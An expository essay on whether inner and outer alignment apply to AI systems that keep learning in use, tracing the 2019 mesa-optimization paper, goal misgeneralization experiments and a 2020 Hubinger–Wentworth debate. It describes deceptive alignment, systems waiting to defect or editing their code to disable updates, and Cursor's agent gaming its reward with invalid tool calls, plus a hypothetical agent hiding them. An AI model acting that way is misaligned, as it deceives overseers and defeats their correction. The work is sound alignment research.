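# Whether inner and outer alignment apply to AI systems that learn without a fixed training objective

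## The split as defined in 2019, and what it assumes

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Since 2019, many people in the field have divided the problem in two. Outer alignment is the match between what the designers want and the objective they train the system on. It fails if, for example, a company wants truthful answers but rewards its chatbot for pleasing people. Inner alignment is the match between the training objective and the goal the trained system ends up pursuing. It can fail even when the company rewards exactly the right thing, because the system may learn a different goal that happened to earn the same rewards in training.

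*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the split between inner and outer alignment. Its definitions fit most easily when people choose an objective, train a system on it, stop training, and then put the system to use. Some systems now keep learning from the people who use them, and engineers may rewrite the reward between updates. Whether inner and outer alignment still make sense for such systems depends on what the definitions require, and the definitions use a few concepts from machine learning.

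### Rewards, losses, policies and updates

A machine-learning system's behaviour depends on its parameters, a long list of numbers. Training changes these numbers to lower a loss, which is a score for how badly the system did, or to raise a reward, which is a score for how well it did. The policy is the rule, encoded in the parameters, that gives each available action a probability in each situation. Reinforcement learning is training a policy on rewards for its actions.

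Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has published a small worked example. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept or ignore. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, suppose that a suggestion should appear only if it has at least a 25% chance of acceptance. They assign a reward of 0.75 to an accepted suggestion, −0.25 to a rejected one and 0 to showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which comes to p − 0.25. At p = 0.4 that is +0.15, and at p = 0.1 it is −0.15, so the best-scoring policy shows the suggestion in one case and nothing in the other. Nobody has to program the 25% rule into the model. (Cursor's real reward is more complicated and takes account of the size of the suggestion, among other things.)

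A gradient update is the step that moves the parameters. Write θ for the parameters and J(θ) for the average reward they earn. The gradient ∇J(θ) is the direction in which a small change of θ raises J fastest, and the update is

θ_new = θ_old + α∇J(θ_old),

where α is a small step size. With a loss the sign is a minus. Policy-gradient methods estimate this direction by trial: the policy acts with some randomness, and the update makes well-rewarded actions more probable and badly rewarded ones less so. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the same loop for ChatGPT. The model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and the update shifts the model towards the higher-rated ones.

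The reward affects the model only as a numerical score for what the model did, and an update does not copy the reward rule into the parameters. The inner alignment problem arises because, when two settings of the parameters produce the same outputs in every situation that comes up in training, training on those outputs does not favor one over the other, even if they would behave very differently elsewhere.

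### Base objectives and mesa-objectives

Hubinger and colleagues use "optimizer" to mean only a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score high on an objective represented explicitly inside the system. A bottle cap is not an optimizer in this sense, because its designer searched for a way to keep water in the bottle and the cap itself runs no search.

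Training is also a search, through settings of the parameters. The learning algorithm is therefore an optimizer, which "Risks from Learned Optimization" calls the base optimizer, and the criterion by which it selects is the base objective. In reinforcement learning this is generally the expected total reward. Suppose the search finds a network that itself plans, predicting where several courses of action would lead and picking the best by some internal standard. That network is a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" had been proposed as the opposite of "meta"), and its internal standard is the mesa-objective. The term refers to the whole network, when the algorithm it runs is a search, and not to a second agent hidden inside it.

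They put the relation between the two objectives into two lines:

θ* = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)].

The first part describes training, which picks the θ whose policy does best by the base objective. The second part defines that policy as the one that does best by the system's own objective, O_mesa. O_mesa affects training's choice of θ only through the policy, so any mesa-objective will pass if the behaviour it produces scores well in the training situations.

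Outer alignment means closing the gap between the base objective and the programmers' intended goal, and inner alignment means closing the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective. A mesa-optimizer is robustly aligned if the second gap stays closed in new situations, and pseudo-aligned if the two objectives agree on past training data but not reliably beyond it. The paper's example is an agent that earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door, in mazes where every door is red. The objectives "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in these mazes, but can earn different rewards in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors.

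"Risks from Learned Optimization" treats deceptive alignment as the most worrying form of pseudo-alignment. A deceptively aligned system behaves well to avoid being modified, while holding a different goal. The paper gives an example on a three-by-three grid, where the base objective is to reach corner A, the mesa-objective is to reach corner B, and the agent plays five episodes. The agent is updated only after each of the first two episodes, and if it goes to B in either one, the update makes it go to A from then on. An agent that knows all this and goes to B immediately gets there once. If it goes to A twice, it avoids modification and can then go to B three times. So an agent whose goal spans all five episodes does better, by its own standard, if it looks aligned during training.

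"Risks from Learned Optimization" lists three conditions for deceptive alignment. The system's objective must extend across parameter updates. The system must be able to model that training selects it for a particular objective, and have some idea what that objective is. It must also expect the threat of modification to go away eventually, either because training ends or because of something it does itself. The paper describes its analysis as speculative and presents no experiment.

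### CoinRun, an inner failure with little room for dispute

The experiment people usually cite came two years later and used a small video game called CoinRun. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to test whether agents can handle levels they have not seen. The agent starts at the far left, avoids obstacles, and collects a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward.

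Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels of this kind, with a reward of 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else, then tested them, with no further training, on levels where the coin lay in a random place. The agents still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the right-hand end. They had learned to go right, which had earned exactly the same rewards as getting the coin throughout training.

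Later work supports this. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The difference could come simply from better survival skills. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment and then made the coin invisible, which hardly changed the agent's rewards. Langosco and colleagues found that, in this game, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

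Langosco and colleagues call the failure goal misgeneralization. An agent in a new environment still acts capably, but it earns low reward because it appears to optimize some reward R′ other than the intended R. To distinguish this from incompetence, they compare how likely the agent's path would be if some goal-directed agent had produced it with how likely it would be if an arbitrary rule with no goal had. Low reward counts as goal misgeneralization when the path is more likely under the goal-directed agent than under the arbitrary rule, which rules out an agent that merely gets stuck.

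They note that the experiment does not demonstrate mesa-optimization, since nobody showed that a CoinRun agent searches over plans using an explicit internal objective of "go right". Shah and colleagues drop the search requirement too, and extend the definition to any learning system that is capable of doing the intended task in the new setting. On their account, outer misalignment is misspecification (the feedback was wrong) and inner misalignment is underspecification (the feedback was right but left several goals open). This broader usage has largely persisted. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) still equates misspecification with outer failure, uses the coin as its example of a correctly specified goal, and adds that both failures can occur in the same system.

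CoinRun is a clear case because its reward is a line of code that applies the same rule to test levels as to training levels. An experimenter can therefore use it to score the agent's new behaviour and tell the two failures apart. A misgeneralizing agent scores low on the reward that trained it, while an agent exploiting a badly specified reward scores high.

The test stops working when the reward comes from people, because there is no formula to run on a new prompt and so there may be no fact about what the reward "would have been". Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, which nonetheless gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. The model may have learned to be informative from innocuous questions and carried this over to harmful ones, which would be an inner failure. But OpenAI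 had told its labelers to put helpfulness first during training, so they might have rewarded that answer, in which case the fault lies in the reward. One of InstructGPT's creators guessed that labelers had disagreed among themselves, and Shah and colleagues leave the case open.

Even in CoinRun, the learned goal is more complicated than the usual summary suggests, because two trained parts of the same frozen system had learned different proxies for the coin. One part, the actor, chooses moves, and the other, the critic, estimates future reward. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall. But when the experimenters made that wall passable, the actor went through it and kept going right in all 114 episodes in which it got there.

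### Three assumptions that often pass for one

Discussions of the split tend to treat three conditions as one under the phrase "a fixed training objective": the objective stays the same, training ends before use begins, and the learned goal is stable once training has ended. A system can violate one of these and satisfy the others.

The 2019 formula assumes a fixed objective, since it contains one O_base with no index for time. Hubinger and colleagues allow developers to train a model that supplies the objective instead of writing it by hand, so the definition can cover a learned reward. A reward that changes is harder to fit, because every statement about a gap between objectives then has to specify a time. An agent that matches Monday's reward may fail to match Friday's even though the agent itself has not changed.

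The paper assumes that training ends less consistently than its reputation suggests. The authors rely on this assumption when they argue that a system's actions no longer depend on the base objective once training has finished, so the mesa-objective determines its behaviour. They also freeze the parameters after the second episode in the grid example. But their definition of pseudo-alignment covers disagreement on future data "either in testing, deployment, or further training", and they note that a mesa-optimizer can behave badly during training. They do not discuss online learning (learning from data as it arrives in use) by name, and whether their definitions cover it anyway was disputed from 2020.

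The assumption that training ends matters most for deceptive alignment. If updates followed all five episodes of the grid example, the first visit to B would rule out every later one. The agent would then reach B at most once, so it would gain nothing by waiting. Hubinger and colleagues recognise this difficulty. They answer that the condition for deception concerns what the system expects, which may be false, and that a threat of modification can disappear in other ways "even if there is no point at which training stops by design". A system might disable the updates, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the software it runs on, or it might assign some probability to the updates ceasing one day. Deception therefore remains possible in a system that never stops learning, but the system needs a plausible way to escape modification, whereas ordinarily it only has to wait for release.

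Some researchers would like that date to matter less, for practical reasons unrelated to deception. *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (2026) argues that deployed reinforcement learning systems should keep learning, and that researchers should treat the tuning of a learning algorithm's settings as part of deployment instead of a hidden phase before it.

Frozen parameters seem to imply a stable learned goal. Hubinger and colleagues say that a system's internal workings entirely determine its mesa-objective. They also describe how a deceptive system's objective could become "effectively locked in", apart from random drift, because it no longer affects the behaviour that training evaluates. That passage is about the later stages of training, though people sometimes read it as a claim about systems in use. They also show how behaviour can change while the goal stays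 the same. Their example is a cleaning robot whose goal is to minimize the amount of stuff in existence, and that mistakenly believes dirt vanishes when it cleans. Once it learns that the dirt still exists, it stops cleaning.

Memory can change a system's behaviour after training even when its parameters stay fixed. In 2019, "Risks from Learned Optimization" called a network that stores information from one episode to the next "completely hypothetical". By 2025 ChatGPT had a memory of its users, and OpenAI reported that this memory made the model's flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Whether the system's goal changes too depends on how one defines a goal. Shah and colleagues always define a goal relative to a setting, so a system need not have one goal across all settings.

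### Four ways in which learning can depart from the 2019 picture

| Case | Does the objective stay fixed? | Does training end before use? | Is the learned goal stable afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Fixed reward, learning never ends | Yes | No | There is no "afterwards" |
| (b) People revise the reward over time | No | Only if they retrain between releases | Only between updates, at best |
| (c) The reward is learned from people during use | No | No | No |
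| (d) The system sets its own goals | No | No | No |

Tree Gridworld, an experiment by Shah and colleagues, is a small example of case (a). An agent on a ten-by-ten grid gets a reward of 1 for each tree it chops, and it learns continuously, with no episodes, resets or separate test. New trees appear faster when more are standing. In the main experiment, the chance of a new tree at each step is about 22% with five trees left, about 9% with one, and one in a million with none. The best long-run policy is to chop sparingly when trees are scarce. But at first the agent is so bad at chopping that chopping faster always increases its reward, so "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible" fit its experience equally well. It gets good at chopping, clears the trees from most of its environments, and earns almost nothing for a long time before it learns to chop sustainably.

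Shah and colleagues had to redefine training and test data to call this goal misgeneralization. At any moment, the training data are everything the agent has experienced so far, and the test data are whatever comes next. The inner alignment question can still be asked under this definition, but its answer changes as the agent learns. Further learning may not correct the problem. When the experimenters set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent drove the trees to extinction and never recovered.

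Cursor's Tab model is a similar commercial case, as long as the company doesn't change its reward rule. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, and according to Jackson and colleagues, releasing a new version and collecting data for the next step takes one and a half to two hours. The cycle has to be short because the policy-gradient estimate is valid only for actions that the current policy took. Each update therefore makes the old data stale, and the company has to release the new version to users before it can begin the next update.

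In case (b), people also change the reward. Cursor trains Composer, its coding agent, on user reactions too, and can ship a new version as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes two exploits. At first, the training process discarded examples in which the model had made an invalid tool call (a malformed request to read a file or run a command). The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail, because those failures then brought no penalty. Cursor began counting invalid calls as negative examples. Later, the model began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written, and Cursor changed the reward function. Cursor made both fixes while the model was in use, and each changed the standard for judging the model's inner alignment.

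The Cursor team argues that cheating is harder to get away with in this arrangement because real users notice. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, is evidence against relying on that. In April 2025 the company released an update that had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its reward signals. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes in the update together weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery. Users who tried the new model before its release had seemed to like it, but OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI was also revising the reward, but in batches. It trained a version, released it, and later trained another. The 2019 picture holds well enough within one batch, but the objective changes between batches.

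In case (c), a second model learns the reward from human judgments, so nobody rewrites it by hand. The standard method comes from *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano and colleagues, 2017). As *B-Pref* (2021) describes it, a person compares two short segments of behaviour and picks the better one. A neural network, the reward model, learns to assign rewards that predict those choices, and the policy trains on those rewards. Because the reward model keeps learning during training, the rewards it assigns for the same behaviour can change. Christiano and colleagues reduced this problem by using algorithms that learn only from the current policy's own actions. If people keep supplying comparisons after release, the objective keeps changing for as long as the system is in use. "Base objective" could then mean the current reward model, in which case an error in that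 model is an outer failure. It could also mean the human judgments the model is trained to predict, in which case the error begins to look like a failure of learning inside the system.

This literature has no equally well-documented machine example of case (d), a system that sets its own goals. The nearest example is human beings, which Hubinger and colleagues use to introduce their subject, with a warning that the example will not bear intense scrutiny. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but people pursue food, company, comfort and love, and some decide to have no children. This is an ordinary inner mismatch. But people also take up new aims during their lives and train themselves towards them, and evolution cannot correct an individual who does so. An artificial counterpart would write its own tasks, score its own attempts and update on the scores. Its designers could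 still ask whether they liked its goals, but they could not ask whether those goals matched the objective they had given it unless they counted the rule by which it chooses goals as the objective.

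## 2020: does the split need training to end?

In 2020 a reader of the 2019 paper asked about continual learning on LessWrong, an online forum where people were discussing inner alignment. The reader could not tell from the paper whether a mesa-optimizer was much of a threat if developers kept updating the model while it was in use, which the reader thought might become the norm. The reader also asked whether any remaining danger came from the damage a misaligned system could do between updates, or from something else.

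Evan Hubinger, the paper's first author, answered that online learning hardly changes the analysis. He also argued the point with fellow alignment researcher John Wentworth in the comments on Wentworth's August 2020 essay. Wentworth held that inner alignment failures arise only in a fairly narrow range of systems, and that one condition for them was something like a training phase that fixes the parameters before the system is used.

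### Every step is a deployment

Hubinger argues that learning online for some number of steps makes pseudo-alignment no less likely than training for the same number of steps. A continual learner's parameters at step t depend on their starting values and on what happened in steps 1 to t − 1. If engineers gave a second system the same starting values, trained it through the same t − 1 steps, then stopped training and released it, the two systems would have the same parameters at step t and so behave in the same way. If one had learned to go right instead of getting the coin, the other would have too.

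Hubinger saw only one difference between training and online learning. People usually think of training as taking place in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do no outside harm. Online learning has no such protection, so he thought it was more dangerous.

One could object that the continual learner can improve after step t, while the released system cannot. Hubinger replied that people can always try to rein in a system that has begun to behave badly, whether or not it is still learning. A catastrophe, however, is by definition something they cannot recover from. Hubinger saw inner alignment as a problem of worst-case guarantees, and an update made after a catastrophe cannot provide one.

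The argument is sound for the comparison it makes, between a continual learner and a system trained for just as long on the same experience. But a developer's actual alternative is usually a system frozen much earlier, after training in a sandbox, and continual learning can improve on that. In CoinRun, a few training levels with misplaced coins were enough to reduce the problem greatly, so an agent that kept learning in such levels might well lose its habit of running past the coin, while a frozen agent would keep it. Whether this matters depends on what the agent does before it improves. A code editor that shows some bad suggestions in the meantime does its users little harm, and later definitions of a low-stakes setting depend on early mistakes being this minor.

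Continued updating also does not guarantee that the learned goal will come to match the objective. Another respondent to the LessWrong question pointed out that natural selection is continual, yet humans still do not pursue reproductive fitness. The respondent thought the problem would arise whenever the environment changes.

Part of the difficulty is that "deployment" can refer to several things that usually happen together. *breaking down the training deployment dichotomy*, a later LessWrong post, advises people who use the word about future AI models to work out which properties they mean. A reply proposes a testing phase between training and deployment, in which the parameters are fixed, the model is sandboxed and failures are acceptable. Hubinger's equivalence removes only the assumption that the parameters stop changing. A continual learner can still go through a testing phase, but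 the results describe a version that the next update will replace, which for Cursor's Tab model could be two hours later.

### Deception with no release date

The reader who asked the question accepted the equivalence for pseudo-alignment in general, but had mainly been thinking of deceptive alignment. They thought continued updates would add a faster-acting threat of modification that the system could recognise more easily. Hubinger agreed that online learning might make it harder for a deceptive system to defect (stop pretending and pursue its own goal).

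He did not think this was necessarily good. A deceptive system that defects early, in ways people can recover from, gives them a warning they wouldn't get from one that waits for a better opportunity. He expected any deceptive system to defect at some point, even if it had to gamble by defecting at random.

Donald Hobson, another respondent, described a system that wants X while training rewards Y. It produces Y until it gets a chance to edit its own code from outside, then deletes the part that performs the updates and pursues X. Someone else observed that this would not require a global catastrophe, since disrupting the training procedure at step t would be enough.

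Suppose a system that defects now gets one step of what it wants before an update removes its goal, but would get 10,000 steps if it could switch the updates off first. If it values all steps equally, it does better by waiting whenever it thinks its chance of getting to switch them off is above 1 in 10,000. That chance is close to 1 when there is a release date, but without one it may be much lower and still exceed the threshold.

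The calculation leaves out two things that favour the developers. It assumes that the system's goal survives the wait, although every update in the meantime can alter the parameters. It also treats the updates as the only threat to the system. *Deceptive Alignment*, a post in the forum version of the 2019 paper, also counts the programmers as a threat, because they could shut down a system that performs badly or decide not to deploy it. A system with no deployment stage cannot be held back from deployment, but the programmers could still shut it down if they noticed that it had disabled its updates.

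The reader doubted that worst-case guarantees were attainable and wanted people to model the risks as probabilities. Hubinger thought guarantees could be achieved by training a model against descriptions of situations in which it might behave unacceptably and by using tools that reveal its internal workings. He also said it is extremely hard to prepare for the change from a situation in which the model can't profitably defect to one in which it can. This bears directly on continual learning, because a deceptive system behaves well until that change, so earlier updates have no bad behaviour to correct.

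### The update rule and Wentworth's test

The exchange under Wentworth's essay began with deception as well. Wentworth thought deception could arise in any setup that relies on people's approval, whether or not the system contains an optimizer, so he did not regard it as an inner alignment problem. He proposed testing whether a problem would still occur if we optimized all the system's parameters at the time of use instead of training it in advance. If it would, he argued, it is not really an inner alignment problem.

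Hubinger said that he would not define inner alignment that way. *Risks from Learned Optimization* asks what objective a learned algorithm has when it is an optimizer, and how to align it. Neither question refers to when training ends. The definition concerns what is inside the model, and Hubinger explained this choice on the podcast AXRP in 2021. He said people need to ask how likely a training process is to produce an optimizer, and he thought this was very hard to answer without knowing what an optimizer looks like internally.

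Wentworth's test came from the view that mesa-optimizers appear because some information reaches a system only when the system is in use, so it needs a way to process that information on the spot. For example, an agent may have to solve mazes it has never seen. Training can't store the route through each maze in the agent's parameters, but it can store a method of searching for routes. If someone could refit all the parameters after seeing the maze, the parameters could hold the route itself and the agent wouldn't need to search.

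To show that a continual learner still needs the search, Hubinger wrote down a simple one. At each step t the policy takes an action a_t, receives a reward r_t, and changes its parameters by the rule

θ_(t+1) = θ_t + r_t ∇log P(a_t | π_θt).

Here π_θt is the policy that the parameters θ_t encode, and P(a_t | π_θt) is the probability of the action taken under that policy. The gradient ∇log P points towards parameters that make that action more probable. Multiplying by r_t scales the change by the reward, so a reward of zero leaves the parameters as they were and a negative reward reverses the direction of the change. The step size is 1.

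Suppose an agent can go left or right, with a single parameter θ that sets the probability of going right to 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At θ = 0, that probability is 0.5. Going right gives a reward of 1, and going left gives 0. If the agent goes right, the gradient is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so θ becomes 0.5 and the probability of going right rises to about 0.62. If it goes left, the reward is 0, so θ stays at 0.

The logarithm is there to make the average come out right. Since ∇log P equals ∇P/P, weighting each possible update by the probability of its action gives

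Σ_a P(a) r(a) ∇log P(a) = Σ_a r(a) ∇P(a),

which is the gradient of the expected reward. A single update is noisy, but on average the rule moves the parameters towards higher expected reward. This is the REINFORCE method, a standard policy-gradient algorithm.

Hubinger argued that the rule describes ordinary reinforcement learning without the deployment stage. The agent still has to choose a_t before it learns from r_t, so if its environment is varied enough to call for search, it will learn to search. If a proxy is simpler or easier to pursue than the base objective, the agent is as likely to learn the proxy as in ordinary training. He made an exception for deception, because a system might act differently if it knew that no deployment stage was coming. Even then, it might expect better opportunities later and behave well for now to avoid modification.

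Wentworth replied that he had meant optimizing every parameter to convergence before every action, which is much more drastic than taking one gradient step between actions. In his view, each step is "runtime" and all the steps before it are "training", so an ordinary continual learner can contain a mesa-optimizer, because it meets each new situation with parameters set by earlier steps. Fully optimizing at every step would probably still produce the same mesa-optimizer, but the fault would then look like a fault in the objective.

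He first wrote that objective as the sum of r_t log P(a_t | π_θ) over all past steps. Hubinger corrected him, since what reinforcement learning optimizes is the expected total reward, E[Σ r_t]. The two can disagree. Suppose an agent has gone left twice, earning 1 each time, and right once, earning 2. Wentworth's sum is then 2 log P(left) + 2 log P(right), which is highest when the agent chooses each direction half the time. If those rewards are typical, the expected reward is highest when it always goes right. So Hubinger suggested the policy

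π* = argmax_π E[Σ r_t | π],

the policy with the highest expected total reward. He agreed that whether π* is aligned is a question of outer alignment, because he had defined outer alignment that way himself.

Wentworth accepted π*, assuming that the sum covers only the steps taken so far. He argued that if π* does not contain the bad mesa-optimizer, fully optimizing at every step removes it, and if π* does contain it, the objective was at fault.

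The dilemma is useful for sorting failures, but it offers little reassurance about any continual learner that could be built. Wentworth himself said that full optimization at runtime would take too much computation. He concluded that solving inner alignment depends on finding more efficient algorithms, whereas nobody knows how to solve outer alignment even with unlimited computing power and data. A real continual learner alternates between small updates and actions. It never reaches π*, so a mesa-optimizer that full optimization would remove can persist for as long as the system runs.

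### Which data does "optimal" cover?

Wentworth developed his side into a post, *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* (Wentworth, 2020). Its main example is evolution. Wanting birth control reduces reproductive success now, but it didn't in the ancestral environment, where none existed. Wentworth calls this an outer failure, because success in the old environment was a poor proxy for success in the new one. He calls masturbation an inner failure. It was possible in the ancestral environment too and presumably wasted a little effort, so a perfect optimizer would have removed it.

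The general argument has the same two cases as the dilemma. Suppose training produces a policy that behaves harmfully. If the policy is optimal for the training objective, then the objective permits harm, which is an outer failure. If it is not optimal, then optimization was imperfect. So if the objective is outer aligned, inner failures can come only from imperfect optimization. Wentworth's model for these failures is the "greedy gene". Each parent passes on a random selection of its genes, but a greedy gene biases that selection in its own favour, so it can persist even if it makes the organism somewhat less fit.

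Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, objected that this made nearly every problem an outer alignment problem. Training environments never match the real world exactly, so any mistake that first appears after deployment would count as a fault in the objective. Wentworth answered that outer alignment required only training methods robust to the differences that matter, not identical environments.

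Wentworth's and Hubinger's definitions classify the CoinRun failure differently. Going right and getting the coin earned the same reward in every training level, so both are optimal there. Wentworth requires every policy that does well in training to do well in use, and by that standard CoinRun is an outer failure. Hubinger said that the expectation in his definition ran over all data, including everything the system meets in use. Only a policy that gets the coin is optimal over all those levels, so by his definition the reward is fine and the failure is an inner one. By the same reasoning, he classed deception as always an inner failure, because a deceptive model has to defect on some data point and so can't be optimal on all of them.

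Wentworth also objected to "all data", because it matters how often each situation occurs. A system that maximizes an average will accept worse results in rare situations for better ones in common situations. Hubinger replied that in reinforcement learning one could take the policy that is optimal in the Markov decision process "the model will actually encounter over its existence". A Markov decision process is a formal description of the situations an agent can be in, how its actions lead from one to another, and what reward it gets. In supervised learning, where a system learns from labelled examples, he thought that frequency did not matter, because a perfect score requires the right answer on every example. Wentworth responded with the example of a system that predicts cancer from MRI scans. With unlimited data, the same image would sometimes come from a patient with cancer and sometimes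 from one without, and the best prediction would depend on which was more common. The optimal answer could therefore change if the proportions differed between training and use.

By the end of the thread, Wentworth had decided that the dispute was largely about words. He restated his claim in an update, saying that outer alignment, no generalization error and full optimization together imply alignment. Hubinger said that the 2019 definitions had been precise but covered only models that really are optimizers, and that people, including him, had since stretched them. He did not think that outer and inner alignment together covered every alignment problem.

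His phrase about the model's existence suits a continual learner well because it does not mention training or deployment, but it also sets a demanding standard. Another commenter complained that under a definition over unlimited data, anyone defending a reward has to consider every situation that could come up. For a system with no planned end, the list of those situations is open-ended.

### What happens when the reward changes

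Both arguments rest on the assumption that one rule produces every r_t, so they apply most directly to case (a), a fixed reward with learning that never ends. Even there, they can lead to different conclusions. In Tree Gridworld, for example, the agent chops trees faster than they can grow back. Wentworth's π* is the best policy over only the steps so far. Over a short record, that means chopping as fast as possible, because a tree left standing at the end has earned nothing, so the objective is at fault when the trees run out. Hubinger's π* is the best policy over the agent's whole existence. If that is long, sustainable chopping earns more, so the reward is fine and the agent has learned the wrong goal, which is also how Shah and colleagues described it.

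In case (b), people revise the reward while the system is learning. The update rule keeps working because it needs only a number at each step. Hubinger's equivalence still holds for the parameters, since θ_t is the same whether or not anyone calls the earlier steps training. But Hubinger meant the equivalence to show that the system is no less likely to be pseudo-aligned. Pseudo-alignment is defined relative to a base objective, so if two reward rules shaped θ_t, someone has to specify which one the system is supposed to match.

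The same gap exists in π*. For example, Cursor's coding agent learned to make invalid tool calls on hard tasks while those calls brought no penalty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest attempt at a hard task scores −0.2 on average, and that an invalid call scores 0 under the old rule and −1 under the new one. Suppose also that the agent gets 100 hard tasks before the rule changes and 20 after.

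| How the 120 tasks are scored | Always an invalid call | Always an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Each task by the rule in force at the time | −20 | −24 |
| Every task by the new rule | −120 | −24 |

If π* must follow one of these two habits throughout, Wentworth's dilemma has two answers for the same agent. Scored by the rules in force at the time, π* makes invalid calls, so the objective is at fault. Scored by the new rule, it makes honest attempts, so full optimization would remove the exploit. Under the first scoring, invalid calls remain the better habit until the 25th task after the change, when the two totals are equal. A third policy, which makes invalid calls before the change and honest attempts afterwards, totals only −4, but nobody could have chosen it in advance without knowing that the change was coming. Anyone formalizing regret against a changing target has to decide whether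 to compare a learner with a policy like that.

Which past rewards should count depends on why the rule changed. Cursor's old rule was a mistake, so it makes sense to rescore the old tasks by the new one. But suppose a company changes its coding style in June. Its rewards for the old style were correct in May, and rescoring those tasks would turn good work into failures. Counting the rewards unchanged would pull the model back towards a style the company no longer uses. Hubinger's update rule doesn't require this choice, because it never returns to old rewards. They matter only through their effect on θ_t, which fades at a rate that depends on the size of the steps and how often similar tasks recur. That rate is a property of the algorithm and doesn't determine which behaviour was aligned.

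A single objective can be restored by treating the people who revise the reward as part of the agent's environment. The reward is then a function of both the situation and the current rule, and this function can stay fixed when the rule changes. Hubinger's definition applies again, but the optimal policy, π*, now depends on how the agent's behaviour affects the revisions. A coding agent that hid its invalid calls, so that Cursor never noticed them and never changed the rule, would earn more reward over its existence than one that made them openly. If hiding them is optimal, the enlarged objective is badly misaligned, even though each revision Cursor made was an improvement.

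This difficulty is inherent in case (c), where the system learns the reward from people during use. According to the Alignment Newsletter's summary of a paper by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues, an agent that learns its reward while optimizing it may gain an incentive to push the learning in a particular direction. Wentworth's test also becomes ambiguous here. Optimizing "all the parameters" could mean optimizing only the policy's parameters, in which case π* exploits whatever errors the reward model currently has. It could also include fitting the reward model's parameters as well as possible to the judgments collected so far, which would remove some errors, but not those in situations nobody has judged.

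In case (d) the system sets its own goals, so the reward r_t is one of its outputs. If the parameters being optimized include those that produce the reward, the best solution is to give the maximum reward whatever the system does. The designers can rule this out by fixing the part that sets goals and scores attempts, but then they have chosen an objective, which makes this an instance of case (a).

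## 2022: definitions for systems that are still being trained in use

Hubinger and Wentworth both compared a system with the best policy for a single reward rule. That leaves open how to classify a failure when people keep correcting the system, and perhaps changing the rule, while it is in use. In 2022, the alignment researchers Richard Ngo and Jan Leike published definitions that help with this. Ngo asked how easily further rewards can change a system's goals. Leike described systems that must work out the goal of each new task, and argued that retraining can correct them when they get it wrong.

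### Ngo's definitions for a system that has stopped learning

Ngo's *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022) offers "three and a half" definitions, called Framings 1, 1.5, 2 and 3. Under Framing 1, the test that worked for CoinRun, misbehaviour is an outer failure if it scores high on the original reward and an inner failure if it scores low. As with InstructGPT, the test becomes unclear when the new situation is very different from training. Ngo notes that there may then be several reasonable ways to extend the original reward, and the classification can depend on which one is used.

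Framing 1.5 instead classifies misbehaviour by its cause. A frozen policy's behaviour in a new environment depends on the rewards it received in training and on its inductive biases, its tendencies to generalize in one way rather than another from the same data. The failure is outer if the rewards were mainly responsible and inner if the biases were. To make this more precise, Ngo suggests asking how much the training rewards would have had to change to prevent the misbehaviour. If correcting a few of them would have been enough, the failure is clearly outer. Rohin Shah, who had worked on the Tree Gridworld experiment, later objected to both framings.

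CoinRun is hard to classify under Framing 1.5. No change to the rewards in the original levels could have taught the agent to tell the coin from the right-hand end, which makes the failure an inner one. But adding a few levels with the coin elsewhere would have largely prevented it. The classification therefore depends on whether "changing the training rewards" includes adding new situations to reward, and a continual learner meets new situations without anyone adding them.

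Framing 2 defines a goal as an internal representation of some feature of outcomes that is strongly correlated with how highly the system values those outcomes. It is a final goal if the correlation remains after accounting for other features, so that the system values the feature for its own sake. Ngo cites an agent DeepMind trained to play the video game Quake III. Particular neurons in the agent activate when its flag is taken or when a teammate holds a flag. Nobody knew exactly how these neurons influenced the agent's behaviour, but Ngo thought it would be very strange if they did not somehow track which outcome was better.

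On this account, a system is misaligned if its final goals correlate poorly with human preferences. The misalignment is an outer failure to the extent that different training rewards could have prevented it. Ngo expected that preventing misalignment by changing the rewards would often be difficult in highly capable systems, because a system with the wrong final goal might earn just as much reward by acting deceptively, and a system that can do many tasks could extend its goals to unfamiliar tasks in many ways.

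The 2019 definition of inner alignment compared a system's goal with its base objective. Framing 2 compares the goal with what people want, and treats the rewards only as one cause of that goal. It is easier to apply when the rewards change, because nobody has to choose which reward rule the system was supposed to match.

### Goal robustness

Ngo expected artificial general intelligence systems to keep receiving gradient updates while in use. Goal robustness, which matters for such systems, is how much additional feedback it takes to change their goals. Ngo adds this property in Framing 3, which he describes as fairly speculative.

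If a system's goals change easily, developers who notice misbehaviour can quickly train the system out of it. If a bad outcome still happens, the rewards they gave during use are mainly responsible, because better rewards would have steered the system away from it. Ngo calls this an online outer alignment failure.

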